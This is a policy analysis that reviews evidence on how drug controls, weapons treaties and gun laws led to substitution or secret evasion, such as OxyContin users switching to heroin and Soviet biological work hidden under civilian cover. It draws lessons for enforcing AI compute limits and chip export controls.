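OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, releases oxycodone over 12 hours. People who misused the drug crushed the original pill to snort or inject it, because crushing released the whole dose at once. In 2010 Purdue introduced a pill that is hard to crush or dissolve, and that August it stopped shipping the original to pharmacies. No other company made the original legally, so nobody could replace the lost supply. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent over the next four years.

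Heroin deaths, roughly flat since 1999, rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014. The timing alone is weak evidence that the reformulation of OxyContin caused the rise, because states were also tightening their rules on painkillers and heroin had become cheaper. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) addresses this by comparing states. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a given year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. The reformulated pill reached every state at the same time, but there was far more misuse for it to prevent in Rhode Island. If it pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen fastest in states with high misuse, and only after 2010.

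In the year after OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, heroin deaths began rising faster in states where misuse of the drug had been more common. Before then, heroin deaths had almost no correlation with OxyContin misuse (0.019), and the trends in high-misuse and low-misuse states were nearly identical. Heroin deaths rose by 3.1 per 100,000 for each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse. Misuse fell by nearly half in the states where it had been most common. A fall of that size in Rhode Island would imply about 1.8 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 a year, compared with a previous total of about 1.1 in the average state.

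Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the increase, so the wider crackdown on prescribing probably did not cause it. Alpert and colleagues calculated that the new pill could account for up to 80 per cent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no effect on overall overdose deaths, but this result is less certain because deaths from prescription opioids had already been growing faster in the high-misuse states.

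Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) reached much the same conclusion in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* by looking for sudden breaks in the trends. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month, faster where heroin had been easier to get. They estimated that one more person died from heroin for every opioid death the reformulated pill prevented.

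Only a minority of OxyContin users seem to have switched to heroin. In a small survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third of 153 users had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 per cent of that third had chosen heroin. Only 3 per cent of those surveyed said they had given up misusing drugs. Because heroin is more lethal than OxyContin, deaths among the minority who switched could cancel out the lives saved among everyone else.

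### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

In mid-1995 the US government moved against suppliers of the chemicals used in methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved, admissions for treatment fell by 35 per cent, and use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. This was a true shortage, in which people consumed less of the drug and it was weaker, whereas the iron law of prohibition predicts a stronger product.

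The price was back to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were nearly back to theirs within 18 months.

American states later restricted sales of cold medicines that people can turn into methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the laws' different dates to estimate their effect, and found that they cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. The amount of the drug needn't have fallen by the same proportion, though. Alpert and colleagues note that earlier controls on particular precursors affected prices only briefly, because producers switched to ingredients that the law didn't cover.

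Precursor controls can also change who makes the drug. Small producers dominated the Czech methamphetamine market before the authorities regulated precursors. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* describes growing involvement of organised crime and foreign nationals afterwards, with no clear improvement in public health. A small producer who relies on cold medicine from a pharmacy has few options when the pharmacy stops selling it, whereas a criminal group can import the ingredients in bulk. The group may be easier to investigate than hundreds of people cooking at home, but it has more money and stronger reasons to hide.

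### One compound at a time, or a whole class

Chemists can often alter an illegal drug slightly so that the law no longer covers it. The results are called new psychoactive substances, and for years governments banned them one by one as they appeared. The UK tried to end this with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which since May 2016 has prohibited the sale of any psychoactive substance that it doesn't specifically exempt. Shops stopped selling these drugs openly. But few if any of the makers were in the UK, and much of the supply came from China, which decided separately what to ban and when.

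*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) compared the two countries' laws with toxicology results from deaths that coroners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland reported between 2007 and 2022. Its data on synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, are the clearest. The table shows how often toxicologists detected the main compounds, and one death can involve several.

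| Compound | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5F-ADB | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 4F-MDMB-BINACA | 3 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| All synthetic cannabinoids | 87 | 63 | 89 | 112 | 14 |

British law already covered all five compounds. China banned 5F-ADB in 2018, and detections of it fell by 45 over the next year. Detections of the next three compounds in the table rose by the same number over that year, from 4 to 49. In May 2021 China banned whole structural families of synthetic cannabinoids instead of single compounds, and detections of every kind fell from 112 to 14.

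Rock and colleagues ran no statistical tests. A laboratory also finds only the drugs it screens for, so a new compound could have gone unnoticed in 2022. Three of that year's 14 detections were of compounds outside China's definition, which suggests that some chemists had already found a way around the ban. Still, the class-wide ban in the producing country achieved what five years of a class-wide ban in the consuming country had not.

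Rock and colleagues also suggest that the British ban drove users of new stimulants back to cocaine, which may be more dangerous. The figures don't support a large effect. Detections of new stimulants fell from 114 in 2015 to an average of about 40 a year afterwards. But China had banned 116 substances seven months before the British law took effect, so it is hard to say which ban was responsible. Cocaine detections rose from 502 in 2015 to 1,779 in 2022, but they had already almost doubled between 2012 and 2015. For switching to explain the whole later rise, about 74 fewer detections of new stimulants would have to account for 1,277 more of cocaine, so users who switched would have had to be about 17 times as likely to die with cocaine in their blood as with the drug they gave up.

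China also banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class in May 2019, but left many of their ingredients on sale. Fentanyl still reached the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) explains that Mexican criminal groups began to make the drug themselves in secret laboratories, with precursors from Chinese companies.

A different family of opioids, the nitazenes, reappeared on illegal markets in the same year. The Swiss company CIBA developed them as painkillers in the 1950s, but side effects such as suppressed breathing kept them out of medical use. They aren't chemically related to fentanyl, so a ban on drugs that are doesn't cover them. *A case of fatal intoxication with the novel synthetic opioid N-pyrrolidino protonitazene* (Wrbas, Sundermann et al., 2025) cites laboratory tests in which the nitazene protonitazene was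 about 3.5 times as potent as fentanyl, and its close relative N-pyrrolidino protonitazene about 25 times. The 23-year-old German it describes died in 2023 after vaping the stronger drug, which had been sold to his group as the weaker one.

It is uncertain how far the fentanyl bans caused the spread of nitazenes. In Rock and colleagues' data, nitazenes were still rare in 2022. After China banned one nitazene, isotonitazene, in 2021, detections of it fell from 17 to 2, while detections of another rose only from 4 to 8. Nitazenes spread widely in the UK in 2023, and researchers have linked this both to the restrictions on fentanyl-type drugs and to a shortage of Afghan heroin. Britain and China each banned nitazenes as a class in 2025, so it is too early to judge the effect on deaths.

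### The fentanyl shortage since 2023

Annual American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in 15 years, to 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the rate had dropped by over a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026) argues that a major disruption to the fentanyl trade caused much of this drop.

The purity of fentanyl powder tested by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) fell from about 25 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent at the end of 2024, and seizures fell as well. On Reddit, complaints about shortages increased in July 2023 and remained common through 2024. Deaths in Canada fell at around the same time. Canada has quite different drug policies, including many centres where people can take drugs under supervision, so a change in American policing or treatment wouldn't explain the fall there, but a problem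 with ingredients from China could.

It is harder to show that the Chinese government caused the shortage. At a summit in November 2023, President Biden and President Xi agreed on a crackdown on suppliers. China says its authorities closed 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025 and removed about 160,000 advertisements. The DEA reports that some Chinese sellers have become wary of supplying foreign customers. Jeffrey Prescott, who sat on the National Security Council committee that discussed the policy, argues in an article for the Carnegie Endowment that American diplomacy brought about the crackdown just as the shortage began.

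But deaths had started to fall months before the summit. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the study, thinks China may have acted before the announcement. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts it, because relations were tense and Beijing would have wanted to publicise any such action. An employee of a chemical company in Hubei told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it still sold controlled chemicals to customers abroad, though less than before. The study, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, describes Chinese action as "one plausible explanation" and inferences about Chinese policy as "inherently speculative".

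The Cato Institute, a critic of the drug war, accepts that a shortage may have contributed to the fall in overdose deaths. But it expects the shortage to be temporary, because traffickers can buy precursors in India or Myanmar or switch to nitazenes, which need different chemicals. It also cites Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who argue that overdose deaths surged during the pandemic and have been returning to their long-term trend. Many of the people most at risk may also have died during the surge, leaving fewer to die later.

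*The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, published in Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction, objects that weaker fentanyl does not mean less of it is on sale, since dealers may sell as many bags as before with less fentanyl in each. This is a fair objection to the word "shortage", but it makes little difference to the claim that traffickers had less fentanyl to put in the bags. Filter adds that people who post on Reddit are not typical users, and that past supply disruptions have led to new harms that usually outweighed the benefits. Peter Reuter, another of the study's authors, disagreed about one of the magazine's examples, the Australian heroin shortage of 2000. He told Filter he was confident that it had substantial benefits, even though methamphetamine use rose afterwards.

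The most detailed challenge is *Fentanyl Purity and Overdose Decline*, which Nabarun Dasgupta and colleagues published in September 2026. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should rise when purity rises as well as fall when it falls. According to the DEA figures, purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent. Over those months the monthly death rate fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 15 per cent in the South, and rose only in the West, by 9 per cent. When purity then dropped, deaths fell by 44 to 49 per cent in all four regions. But many things were changing after the pandemic, and deaths correlated more closely with inflation, which nobody thinks was causing overdoses, than with fentanyl purity.

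Their test also has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what dealers sell on the street. If that change explains part of the doubling in purity, there was less reason for deaths to follow it. The same problem affects a comparison of the start and end of the period. Purity in September 2024 was 11.2 per cent, only slightly lower than in July 2022, yet the death rate in the Northeast had fallen from 2.46 to 1.07 per 100,000 a month. Either something other than purity reduced deaths, or the police figures are too unreliable to settle the question.

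Evidence that doesn't depend on police seizures gives some support to the shortage theory. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports falling concentrations in people entering treatment. In *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, Midgette and Reuter (2026) tested two popular alternatives to the shortage theory, which is Reuter's own: wider access to the overdose antidote naloxone and looser rules for prescribing buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction. They found neither change large enough to explain why fentanyl deaths fell by about half between June 2023 and August 2025. A disruption in supply probably explains part of the fall, but nobody has shown how large a part, and the case that Beijing caused the disruption rests mostly on timing that doesn't quite fit.

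### Why some shortages last

A concentrated supply is a strong point of control only if users can't get a close substitute from someone else. Purdue was the only supplier of OxyContin, and it permanently removed the original version of the pill from the market. Opioids as a whole did not become scarce, because heroin dealers were already selling something similar enough.

When a control restricts an ingredient, the relevant substitute is another way to make the drug. Methamphetamine producers recovered in months because they could find other ingredients. Jonathan Caulkins, who also worked on the fentanyl study, told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that when traffickers lose supplies, "They can usually just replace it." That makes the recent fall in fentanyl deaths unusual. CISSM's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, a University of Maryland summary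 of the study, notes that the fall has already lasted longer than many experts expected, although producers still have other chemicals and methods available. If reduced supply is the reason, producers can evidently have an alternative in principle without having one that works at scale.

Supplier states can act on companies that a consumer country can't reach, as the British data on synthetic cannabinoids suggest, but their cooperation is unreliable. China's help with fentanyl has often collapsed when relations with Washington worsened. *What Washington Can Do to Address Fentanyl Flows from China* (Felbab-Brown, Caulkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how it resumed in late 2023, and how the Trump administration imposed tariffs in 2025 to demand more. In November 2025 China said it would require export licences for precursors bound for North America. Few governments have the regulators to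 enforce such rules on a large chemical industry, so when several countries make an ingredient, buyers may get it from the one that monitors its industry least.

For advanced chips, two of these conditions favour a lasting shortage, because there are very few suppliers and the states that host them have so far mostly cooperated with the United States. The third is less certain, because Chinese developers can turn to Huawei's chips, rented capacity or more efficient methods. The OxyContin case suggests that having a single source does little to make a shortage last when the substitute is good enough. But AI developers, unlike painkiller users, need great quantities, so a substitute for chips has to be available in bulk as well as adequate in quality.

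## How weapons programmes responded to limits and bans

Weapons treaties are better evidence than drug laws of what states might do under an agreement on AI. The governments that negotiate an arms limit are usually also the ones it restrains, whereas drug traffickers have no say in the laws that restrict them. Governments also have shipyards, laboratories and secret budgets they can use to get round a limit. Several weapons treaties set numerical limits, and some had inspectors to check them.

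### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted a battleship-building race between the United States, Britain and Japan. It fixed their battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, gave France and Italy smaller shares, and stopped most new construction for ten years. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning 1994) explains that delegates chose tonnage because it was simple and because a ship's guns, speed and armour usually went with its size. Training compute is a similar stand-in for what an AI model can do.

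Cruisers were medium-sized warships that scouted for the battle fleet and guarded merchant shipping. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the treaty let a navy build as many as it liked, provided each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than eight inches. France had insisted on keeping 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain would not limit the cruisers and destroyers it needed to fight them.

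Cruisers had normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, but after the treaty navies planned to build up to the limit. In 1923 Japan began four cruisers of 10,000 tons and the British naval staff recommended seventeen. The US Navy's General Board, a committee of senior officers, asked for sixteen, and Congress authorised eight in December 1924. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) complained that the conference had created "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although European navies had found no need for it in the war.

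Fanning's account makes the treaty look less responsible for big cruisers. American officers had admired a British wartime cruiser of 9,750 tons, and a 1920 plan already called for ten American ships of 10,000 tons. The United States had few bases in the Pacific, so its navy wanted ships with large fuel tanks. The American delegation proposed the 10,000-ton limit on the advice of the navy's General Board. The treaty therefore did not push the US Navy towards big cruisers, though it probably helped to make the size that navy preferred the standard for the others.

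The new cruisers did not cancel out the savings on battleships. People joked at the time that the naval race had slowed from "a fast gallop to a slow trot". Many Americans thought the conference had made further naval spending unnecessary, and a House subcommittee cut $100 million from the navy's 1923 budget.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total cruiser tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan and limited each destroyer to 1,850 tons. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* entry, the destroyer limit stopped navies from building larger ships and calling them destroyers. Japan still built cruisers with smaller guns, which counted towards a separate allowance, and refitted them with eight-inch guns after leaving the treaty system. France and Italy never accepted the 1930 limits on cruisers. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation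 1927-1936*, concludes that the system was vulnerable because it was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive".

None of this made navies much harder to monitor. A cruiser took years to build in a known shipyard, and naval attachés could count the hulls. Tonnage was harder to check, and both Japan and Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit.

### Nuclear tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. American, Soviet and British testing moved underground, while France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, according to *Long-range transport of radiocaesium derived from global fallout and the Fukushima accident*. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, found that the test treaties had not reduced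 the amount of testing.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 pushed nuclear testing underground, as its negotiators knew it would. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on how many inspections a year each would allow on its territory to check suspicious tremors, so they banned only the tests they could detect from outside. The treaty still reduced a serious health hazard, because the countries that complied with it stopped spreading fallout.

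Underground nuclear tests were harder to detect than tests in the open air, and governments responded by improving their instruments. By 1988, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, virtually all experts agreed that seismic stations could reliably monitor explosions above 10 kilotons (the energy of 10,000 tons of TNT), even if the testing country was trying to cheat. The office also argued that treaties generally make monitoring easier because they require each side to help the other check compliance. Methods for monitoring nuclear tests improved a great deal, whereas critics who expect compute limits to reduce visibility tend to treat the regulator's methods as fixed.

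In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the two sides arrived at that number. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100. Overnight, the American side learned that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, and it raised its offer before the Soviets could reply. Seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, but the highest interfered least with the American weapons programme.

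The treaty did not take effect until 1976, and both countries could use the interval to test the large warheads they would need later. Some American tests had yields two to seven times the future limit. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory testified in 1987 that these tests had provided enough data for the next generation of missiles, and that he assumed the Soviets had done the same. Developers could similarly rush to finish their largest training runs before an announced compute cap took effect.

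The negotiators were more careful about loopholes. A companion treaty applied the same limit to explosions for civil engineering, so that nobody could disguise a weapons test as an excavation. It also capped the total yield of several explosions set off together, much as a compute rule might add up the compute used in each part of a divided training run. Because weapons designers can't predict a yield exactly, both treaties allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

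Even so, the two governments spent more than a decade arguing about whether the Soviet Union was cheating. American seismologists estimated the size of an explosion from the waves it sent through the earth, using a formula based mostly on tests in Nevada. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, but the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the formula made Soviet tests look larger than they were. It had also overestimated an American explosion in Alaska in 1965, giving 300 kilotons instead of 80.

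In 1977, the Carter administration began correcting its estimates of Soviet test yields for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that this merely reclassified apparent violations of around 300 kilotons as compliant. In 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviets had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed such accusations on a failure to allow properly for the differences between the test sites. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might measure above the limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over it.

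Some readings above the 150-kiloton limit are inevitable even when tests are legal. The US government said it could measure Soviet yields to within a factor of two, which means that 95 out of 100 estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half would be above the limit. But a country could not exploit this uncertainty for long. A 300-kiloton test has an even chance of measuring above 300 kilotons, while a 150-kiloton test would do so only about once in 40 times. After five 300-kiloton tests, the chance that none had measured above 300 would be about 3 per cent.

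Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. They were not neutral, as Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned against testing. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so that study and their paper are not independent sources. But the dispute's outcome supports their argument. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure an explosion at their test sites. These experiments succeeded and led to ratification in December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The original treaty had provided for an exchange of test data that would have reduced the uncertainty, but only after ratification, and the US Senate withheld ratification partly because of that uncertainty.

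By then the limit mattered less, because more accurate missiles needed less powerful warheads and designers could better predict a large weapon's performance from a small test. This resembles Dean Ball's argument that AI developers will need less compute for a given result whether or not a law measures compute.

### American gun laws

The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 prohibited the manufacture and sale of certain new semi-automatic guns for ten years. It listed some models by name and covered others that combined several features, such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount. It also banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. Owners could keep and resell guns and magazines they already owned.

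Manufacturers removed enough of the features listed in the ban to comply and went on selling otherwise similar guns. The Violence Policy Center's *New Study Reveals More Than 40 Gunmakers Currently Marketing Assault Weapons* (2004) counted makers in 22 states and estimated that the industry had marketed more than a million of these guns since the ban. The centre campaigned for a stricter law, so it had reason to stress the evasion. But opponents of the ban also considered the features in the legal definition "largely cosmetic", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*.

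The most thorough evaluation is Koper, Woods and Roth's *Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004). In the six cities they examined, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17 to 72 per cent, mostly because of a drop in the use of assault pistols. They found no clear decline for rifles, partly because criminals could use legal look-alikes. Other guns with large magazines also offset much of the reduction, since millions of older magazines remained in circulation and dealers could still import more. By most estimates, assault weapons were used in only about 2 per cent of gun crimes before the ban, so even a completely successful ban would have had little effect on overall violence. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Koper could not clearly attribute any of the recent national fall in gun violence to the ban.

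The look-alike rifles defeated much of the law's purpose without making guns harder to trace. Licensed companies made them, stamped them with serial numbers and sold them through licensed dealers. Tracing became harder when people began assembling guns at home from kits. The main part of a kit was not quite finished, so until 2022 federal officials did not generally count it as a firearm, and sellers didn't have to give it a serial number or check the buyer's background. The US Justice Department reported that police had recovered about 20,000 suspected home-made guns in 2021, ten times as many as in 2016.

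Some of that increase may reflect police learning to recognise and report these guns. Avoidance of the serial-number rule can't fully explain the rest, because the rule dates from 1968 and the kits became popular only decades later, when they were easy to buy online and finish at home. A rule that took effect in August 2022 extended the definition of a firearm to many of the kits, and the Supreme Court upheld it in March 2025. The 2022 rule, like the 1930 cap on cruiser tonnage, came years after the gap in the earlier limits had become obvious.

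### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the naval and nuclear treaties by banning a whole class of weapon, but it included no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, joined it, and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the programme, date the start of its second and more ambitious phase to the early 1970s. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

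In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, at first found this plausible. In the 1990s he led a team that visited the city and showed that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people but stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. In 1989 a director at Biopreparat, an organisation within the programme, defected to Britain and gave Western governments their first detailed account of it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

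The Soviet biological weapons programme was already decades old, and had always been secret, when the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The convention changed how the programme was disguised and perhaps increased the reward for keeping it. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet Union would have weapons its main rival lacked, although some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. A cap on AI would create a similar temptation to cheat, because a developer that secretly exceeded it would gain an advantage over rivals that complied.

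The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and admit inspectors. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria is the best-known violator. It joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept some back. International investigators concluded that its forces had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017 and dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that members don't have to declare, although using it as a weapon is illegal.

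Inspections probably explain some, but not all, of the difference between the two conventions. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia wanted to get rid of their ageing stockpiles. Chemical arsenals are also bulky, while a biological weapons laboratory can look much like one that makes vaccines. That resemblance made cheating easier and is one reason governments have never agreed on how to inspect for it.

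### Iraq after the 1981 air strike

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and international inspectors had been visiting the site. The reactor was poorly suited to making material for a bomb, and Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried.

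Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Inspectors visited only the sites Iraq declared and had missed most of the work. Its full extent came out after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

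This is the closest of the weapons cases to what critics of compute limits predict, because a facility that inspectors could visit was replaced by several they didn't know about. But an air strike, unlike a licence requirement or a reporting duty, shows a government that it is vulnerable and so gives it a new reason to want the weapon. The case is more relevant to proposals to enforce an AI treaty by attacking data centres. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such strikes may halt a programme temporarily, but can also push it into secrecy and give the attacker a false sense of security.

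### Why so few countries have nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the journal *International Security* in 2014 that export controls on nuclear technology deserve little of the credit for the low number.

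Kemp studied how some twenty countries developed gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Most succeeded largely on their own, with small teams and fairly ordinary industrial equipment. Controls on specialised parts could slow such a country but not stop it, because it could use a simpler design. Kemp reasoned that if so many countries could have built a bomb and so few did, most must have decided they didn't want one, and that governments should pay more attention to what shapes that decision.

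The political scientist Nicholas Miller offered one answer in *International Organization* the same year. He argued that American sanctions' poor record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes already under way is misleading, because the countries with most to lose from sanctions never start one. After Congress made sanctions close to automatic in the late 1970s, any country that relied on the United States for trade or protection had to expect them if it started a programme. From then on, only isolated governments such as North Korea's did so, and they were the least likely to give in. Miller supported his argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and with case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, both of which gave up weapons programmes under American pressure.

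A decline in new programmes could have other causes, such as the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty over the same years, and it is hard to prove why a country didn't do something. Miller's argument still helps correct a bias in any history of evasion, including this one, because hidden programmes that are exposed attract more attention than programmes a government quietly decided against, which leave little trace.

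For AI, this kind of deterrence should work on countries that depend on American chips, cloud services or military protection. It is much less likely to work on China, and it would hardly restrain the United States, which would be the country doing the deterring.

### Comparing compute with uranium

In an appendix to their paper on compute governance, Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Both start from something that is hard to produce, process it in large and expensive facilities, and have peaceful as well as dangerous uses. Regulators can measure training in FLOP and uranium by its degree of enrichment. Nuclear inspectors track uranium from the mine to the reactor, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre in a similar way.

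The supply of chips looks easier to control than that of nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some stages of chip production depend on a single company. Kemp's finding is also less discouraging for chip controls, because slowness is a greater obstacle in AI. A patient country can make a few bombs with crude centrifuges, but a developer with crude chips needs far more of them, and competitors may have moved on by the time it has trained its model. Slowness matters less if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, because a patient developer can still reach that level.

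Smuggled chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Uranium's radioactivity allows customs officers to look for it at borders and inspectors to check samples against a country's declarations. Inspectors can also infer something about a government's intentions from how far it enriches uranium, since ordinary power reactors don't need weapons-grade uranium, but they can't tell from a training run's FLOP count whether the model is for drug discovery or cyberattacks.

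The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest once a model has been trained, because a thief can copy a stolen model but not a stolen bomb. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has rarely been enough to get one, because the material is so hard to make, while anyone with some expertise and a model's parameters can skip the expensive training stage. Publishing a model is therefore closer to handing out enriched uranium than to publishing a bomb design.

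Another difference, which matters more each year, is that the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and has not changed much in decades. An inspector's definition of a worrying quantity of uranium therefore stays useful, but a compute limit needs regular revision to keep covering the same abilities.

Nuclear inspectors also have decades of experience and ways to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. AI has partial equivalents. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a feature of recent chips that lets a developer and an evaluator run an agreed test without the developer revealing the model or the evaluator revealing the questions, though it would probably not withstand a determined government. Experts consulted on monitoring devices built into chips disagreed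 about whether they could work between rival states. The most optimistic thought such states could have devices usable in production within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

The nuclear control system also developed in response to failures. India's nuclear test in 1974 led other countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear work led to wider inspection powers in 1997. Sastry and colleagues would prefer AI rules to be in place before a crisis. But if nuclear history is a guide, the first AI agreement will have large gaps, and governments will close them only after someone has exploited them.

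### What made evasion likely

The restrictions differed both in how people responded and in whether the response made the activity harder to monitor.

| Restriction | Main response | Harder to monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship limits, 1922 | More large cruisers | Hardly |
| Ban on tests in the open, 1963 | Underground tests | Yes, until seismology improved |
| 150-kiloton limit, 1974 | Large tests before it took effect, smaller ones after | No, but governments disputed the measurements |
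| Assault weapons ban, 1994 | Legal look-alikes | No |
| Serial numbers on guns | Home-assembled kits | Yes |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Soviet programme under civilian cover | Yes |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1997 | Most members destroyed their stocks; Syria hid some | No, for most members |
| Air strike on Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Secret weapons programme | Yes |

When a rule banned something but left a close substitute legal, people generally switched to the substitute openly. Britain had no reason to hide a cruiser it was free to build, and gunmakers advertised their look-alikes of banned guns. Home-assembled guns are the exception, because they were legal but escaped record-keeping. A compute threshold for reporting has the same weakness, since a developer just below it may lawfully tell the regulator nothing.

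States turned to secrecy when they still wanted weapons they could no longer have openly. The Soviet Union and Iraq both hid their programmes for years, partly because nobody had the right to inspect the sites where the work went on. A compute cap would put a determined government in much the same position, but a reporting threshold would not. Although inspection doesn't remove the motive for secrecy, it makes secrecy harder, especially for activities that need large, distinctive facilities. In this respect, a frontier training run is more like a chemical stockpile than a biological laboratory, at least while it needs tens of thousands of chips in one place.

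The severity of a restriction did not reliably predict how much evasion followed. The Chemical Weapons Convention is as absolute as the Biological Weapons Convention, yet its members destroyed nearly all the weapons they had declared, largely because most of them no longer wanted them. By contrast, governments and companies want advanced AI more each year, so an AI cap would have to work without the advantage that helped most in the chemical case.

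## Do firms design chips and models to stay under the limits?

American gunmakers responded to the 1994 assault weapons ban by removing the listed features from their guns and continuing to sell them. Nvidia similarly redesigned its AI chips to stay under the US export limits introduced in October 2022, and those redesigns are the clearest evidence that AI firms design products around legal limits. There is much less evidence that developers scale back their models for the same reason.

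### The A800 and H800

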